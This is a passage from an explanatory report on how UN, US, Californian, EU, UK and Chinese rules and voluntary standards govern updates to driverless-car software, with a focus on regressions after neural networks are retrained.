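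A halt during school hours would have given children in Austin similar protection while engineers looked for the remaining causes. Some riders would have travelled with human drivers, who also illegally pass school buses, so the size of the benefit depends on rates of illegal passing per encounter that Waymo hasn't published.

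## What the rules require when driving software changes

Waymo installed its fix for the school-bus fault without asking a regulator for approval, because US federal law doesn't require it. Europe, Japan and many other places use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. A later change to the design can require another decision from the authority. The main international rules for such changes come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

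### The UN regulations

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) has governed software updates to road vehicles since 22 January 2021. It requires the manufacturer to have an audited software update management system, which is documented procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a software vendor's guide, the manufacturer must be able to prove at any time which version runs on which vehicle type and whether an update affects that type's approval.

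On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted two parallel texts that set out how well a car must drive, which Regulation 156 doesn't do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two because vehicle rules rest on two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

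As of December 2026, neither Regulation 185 nor the global technical regulation binds manufacturers by itself. A 30 July notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries in the 1958 Agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or opt out. The global technical regulation has no force in a country until it is written into that country's law.

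The two texts have much the same content. The manufacturer must present a safety case for the driving system, supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It must also have a safety management system, which assessors audit, with procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report safety-related incidents and failures. The cars must also record safety-relevant data (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*).

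Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the guidance that would leave manufacturers to explain how they apply this benchmark, without favouring any approach.

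### One retrained network, step by step

In the invented example from earlier, engineers retrained a perception network on pedestrians in heavy rain. It became better at avoiding pedestrians in rain but worse at avoiding cyclists at dusk. Suppose Regulation 185 has taken effect and the car has approval under both it and Regulation 156.

The manufacturer first decides whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and its update procedures must include this check. If the update does, the manufacturer must get an extension or a new approval from the authority before releasing it. If the manufacturer concludes that the approval is unaffected, it records its reasons and can release the update without further approval.

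After retraining a system, a manufacturer has only a weak argument that the approval still holds, even if the sensors, the object classes and the ODD haven't changed, because the safety case contains test results for the old weights. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the World Forum's documents, a retrained system would count as a new version under a working paper on AI in vehicle safety systems. It would need fresh validation, verification and assessment, followed by a controlled release under Regulation 156.

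But regulators are still working out the thresholds for software updates. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the drafting group put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of topics for future work. The final drafts of the next amendments may not arrive until January 2029.

The safety case largely determines what engineers must retest after retraining, since every claim that depends on detecting people or vehicles needs new results. Engineers who meant to change only how the system detects pedestrians in rain must also retest how it detects cyclists at dusk. A late amendment to the global text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Engineers would have to recheck those limitations after retraining.

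The authority can run its own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a paper on updates to vehicles no longer in production recommends avoiding duplicate tests where possible. That makes sense for unchanged brakes, but running the old cyclist tests on the new network isn't duplication, because only a repeat can show which cases the network no longer handles.

The manufacturer must also record the software version. Regulation 156 uses an identification number called the RXSWIN. UL's *Software Update Management System* describes how an inspector can read this number from the vehicle to check the approval status of its functions. A newer series of amendments makes the number mandatory for updates after a car's registration. If the car hits a cyclist, investigators can use the number to identify the approved software. To find out whether the previous version would have detected the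 cyclist, they also need the weights of both versions and the sensor recording.

UL also describes a requirement to restore the previous state when an update fails or is interrupted. This protects the owner from a half-installed update, but it doesn't help if the new network installs correctly and then fails to detect cyclists.

After release, the authority learns about problems through the manufacturer's reports. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, so whether the authority learns of a close pass at dusk depends on how the thresholds define a critical occurrence. The drafting group lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions don't address, although a remote assistant's wrong answer led to one of Waymo's school-bus violations.

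All this depends on an authority that can judge a manufacturer's work on neural networks. According to the proposal to set up the World Forum's AI group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, authorities and their technical services lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development. Under the 1958 Agreement, other countries rely on the first authority's decision, so one inexperienced authority could let a bad update into many countries. The session reports record that Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on authorities' competence also covered those receiving an approval, and the British representative replied that it covered only the authority granting it.

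### Learning during use

Participants in the UN discussions have long assumed that a vehicle's software stays fixed between releases. At a 2022 meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an expert from the International Telecommunication Union said that engineers would need to freeze and test AI software before deploying it. The carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval must first be approved under Regulation 156. Under a 2023 draft resolution, updates should not significantly change certified functions unless those functions are certified again.

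According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the recent working paper, "learning does not occur as incremental training in the field" in regulated safety systems. This is a description in a non-binding document, not a legal ban. But Regulation 156 has nearly the same effect as a ban, because the manufacturer can't assess each adapted version before the car uses it.

A manufacturer could instead seek approval for fixed software that includes a learning procedure and its limits. This might work for a program like the one in openpilot that learns a single value, the steering delay, because engineers can test the whole range of values it is permitted to learn. None of the safeguards for test-time adaptation provides comparable evidence for a perception network.

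The World Forum's AI group has begun to discuss forgetting by name. In June 2026 Canada proposed adding "regression or catastrophic forgetting" to the descriptions of risk in the group's draft reference document, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The draft already covered distribution shift. The United Kingdom had proposed adding poor management of changes to AI systems, and Germany and Japan wanted the document to recommend test criteria and thresholds. The American carmakers' group AAPC argued that the document shouldn't pre-empt regulatory requirements. The group's schedule runs to June 2027. Because the document is only a reference, mentioning forgetting in it would not oblige any manufacturer to measure forgetting.

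### No numerical limit on regressions

The UN regulations and the EU, US federal and Californian rules set no limit on forgetting or on how many previously passed cases an update may fail.

Vehicle rules sometimes contain exact limits on driving behaviour. The older UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets a minimum following distance equal to the car's speed multiplied by a time gap. At 60 km/h the gap is 1.6 seconds, which gives 26.7 metres, according to the copy of the text on Lexploria. If the deployed version keeps 35 metres at that speed and the update keeps 27, the update passes, because the limit does not depend on the previous version's behaviour.

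The human benchmark in the new regulations has the same weakness as Waymo's. It allows an update that is worse than the deployed version, as long as the update is still better than a human driver.

According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the global text avoids a single bright-line performance metric. This is reasonable because a company could tune its software to satisfy such a metric while neglecting other situations. Regulators could still require manufacturers to compare each update with the deployed version, without prescribing the result. The manufacturer would report every group of tests in which the update does worse and explain why the loss is acceptable. For the retrained network, the report would feature its worse results with cyclists prominently.

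### The United States and California

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover areas including brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project on how 81 of these standards apply to new vehicle designs, including automated ones. The standards don't test whether a neural network recognises a cyclist at dusk, so a manufacturer can deploy a retrained network without regulatory approval.

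Federal oversight of driving software changes comes mainly after release. Software that creates an unreasonable risk to safety is defective, and the manufacturer must report the defect and provide a remedy. The remedy can be another update, which NHTSA doesn't have to approve before release.

The American system lets a company distribute a good fix within days. Under type approval, the same fix may have to wait for the authority if it affects the approval, although the company can take the cars off the road or shrink the ODD in the meantime. But under the American system, the public may encounter a bad update before anyone outside the company has examined it.

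NHTSA also collects crash reports from companies that operate automated cars. In 2026 it sought to renew this programme for three years, with simpler requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. Crash reports are a poor way to find regressions that haven't yet hurt anyone, as when automated cars passed stopped school buses without hitting a child.

The new global regulation might eventually change federal practice. In January, NHTSA asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) whether the draft conflicts with US standards and how it might affect innovation. Countries in the 1998 Agreement are expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, or to explain in writing why they can't. A late amendment replaced "approval authority" with "assessment", which makes the text easier to use in a country without such an authority. Adoption would still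 require a separate US rule.

States can add their own conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. The deployment permit is tied to an ODD, so the department has to approve an expansion into new territory. A company that carries passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

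This system is less suited to a network retrained for the same roads, which may change thousands of driving decisions without changing the territory, speeds or weather the company's permit covers. California's stronger power is to restrict or suspend operations after a problem, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Since July 2026, state law has also allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Unlike crash reports, these notices can reveal a regression before a collision, but only if an officer sees the violation.

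### The EU, the United Kingdom and China

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently consolidated in March 2026, sets the EU's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. These rules already apply, while Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect.

The EU's AI Act applies to type-approved vehicles mostly indirectly. They remain under existing vehicle law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new type-approval rules on AI safety components. A carmaker therefore doesn't have to put a retrained perception network through the Act's own conformity assessment.

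The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to the high-risk systems it covers directly. For systems that continue to learn after sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. In *Europe’s Regulatory Approach to Continuous Learning AI*, von Mühlenen, Haase and Doorn give the medical case for allowing such learning. They expect models that continually adapt to new data to make treatment more accurate and personal, but they call for guardrails.

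The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and regulating cars in use. As Gardner noted in July 2026, the government still has to develop the detailed legislation, including requirements for monitoring after release, so it is too early to know how the British rules will apply to a retrained network.

China's requirements are more detailed. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (Level 3) and cars that don't need a person to take over within their ODD (Level 4). New vehicle types must comply from July 2027 and all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a Level 3 car's user doesn't take over, the car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, with its hazard lights on. Engineers can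 repeat a test of that behaviour after every update more easily than they can repeat a general comparison with a careful driver.

### What the voluntary standards add

Technical standards give more detail than these laws on how to find and manage such failures. ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are voluntary, but a customer's contract may require a company to follow one, and a regulator or court may treat it as evidence of good practice. The UN's AI group includes all three in its literature review, so they could influence later regulations.

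ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a network may miss a cyclist while running exactly as designed. Under the standard, developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the hazardous ones and discover the unknown ones. They have to sort the scenarios again after retraining, because it can turn a safe scenario, such as a cyclist at dusk, into a hazardous one.

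ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, specifically addresses AI in road vehicles. According to the safety consultancy exida (2025), it covers data, verification and validation, safety analysis, assurance arguments and measures during operation. An engineer who follows it would therefore examine the new rain recordings as well as the new test scores. If nearly all the recordings came from midday, that might explain why the network got worse at dusk.

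UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case, and Philip Koopman was its principal author. Companies that follow it should keep the safety case valid as the system changes and track indicators that would show a claim to be false. The standard doesn't set a level of driving performance. Suppose a company claims that its car detects 99% of cyclists at dusk in time to stop. If the rate drops to 97% after an update, the claim no longer holds, even if there has been no crash, and the company has to fix the network or revise the case.

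In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the United Kingdom's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names a fourth standard, ISO 24089, as the closest match to Regulation 156. The standard covers the engineering of software updates and, like the other three, lets the company decide how many regressions are acceptable.

### Approving changes in advance

Type approval is hard to combine with monthly retraining if every new set of weights needs a full review. TÜV Rheinland's *Continuous Homologation* argues for frequent, incremental approvals instead of complete recertification after major changes. TÜV Rheinland sells testing and certification, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but the problem it addresses is real.

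US medical device regulation has a more developed process for handling software changes. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For devices that use AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application if each update meets the plan's criteria.

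A similar plan for the perception network could allow retraining on new recordings as long as the sensors, network design, object classes and ODD stay the same, so it would not cover a new city. The plan could also set the limit that vehicle rules lack, for example by allowing the detection rate to fall by no more than 1 percentage point in any group of scenes.

Such a limit would need a lot of data. Suppose a harmless update loses 2% of the scenes that the deployed version handled and gains another 2%. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate hasn't fallen by more than 1 point, engineers need

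n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.04 / 0.01² ≈ 2,500 scenes

in each group, if the scenes are independent. With ten groups, the update would still have only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 95% takes about 7,100 scenes per group. Cyclists at dusk may be common enough for this, but people lying in the road are not.

The plan should also limit how much worse an update may be than the version the authority originally reviewed, so that small losses don't add up over successive updates.

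Medical devices are an imperfect model for driving. Many have one narrow task, such as marking a possible bleed on a brain scan, and experts can label a test set that measures most of what matters. Often a doctor also checks the result. A perception network passes its output to a planner several times a second, and nobody in a robotaxi checks it. A small change may matter only once the car has acted on the output, so the plan would need closed-loop tests of the whole system in addition to detection rates.

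Planner updates are less suited to advance approval than perception updates. In ContinualDrive, the same training procedure could produce very different planners depending on the order of the data, so approving the procedure would have given little assurance about the resulting planner. An authority could reasonably start by pre-approving perception updates inside an unchanged ODD, where engineers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings, and keep reviewing each new planner individually.
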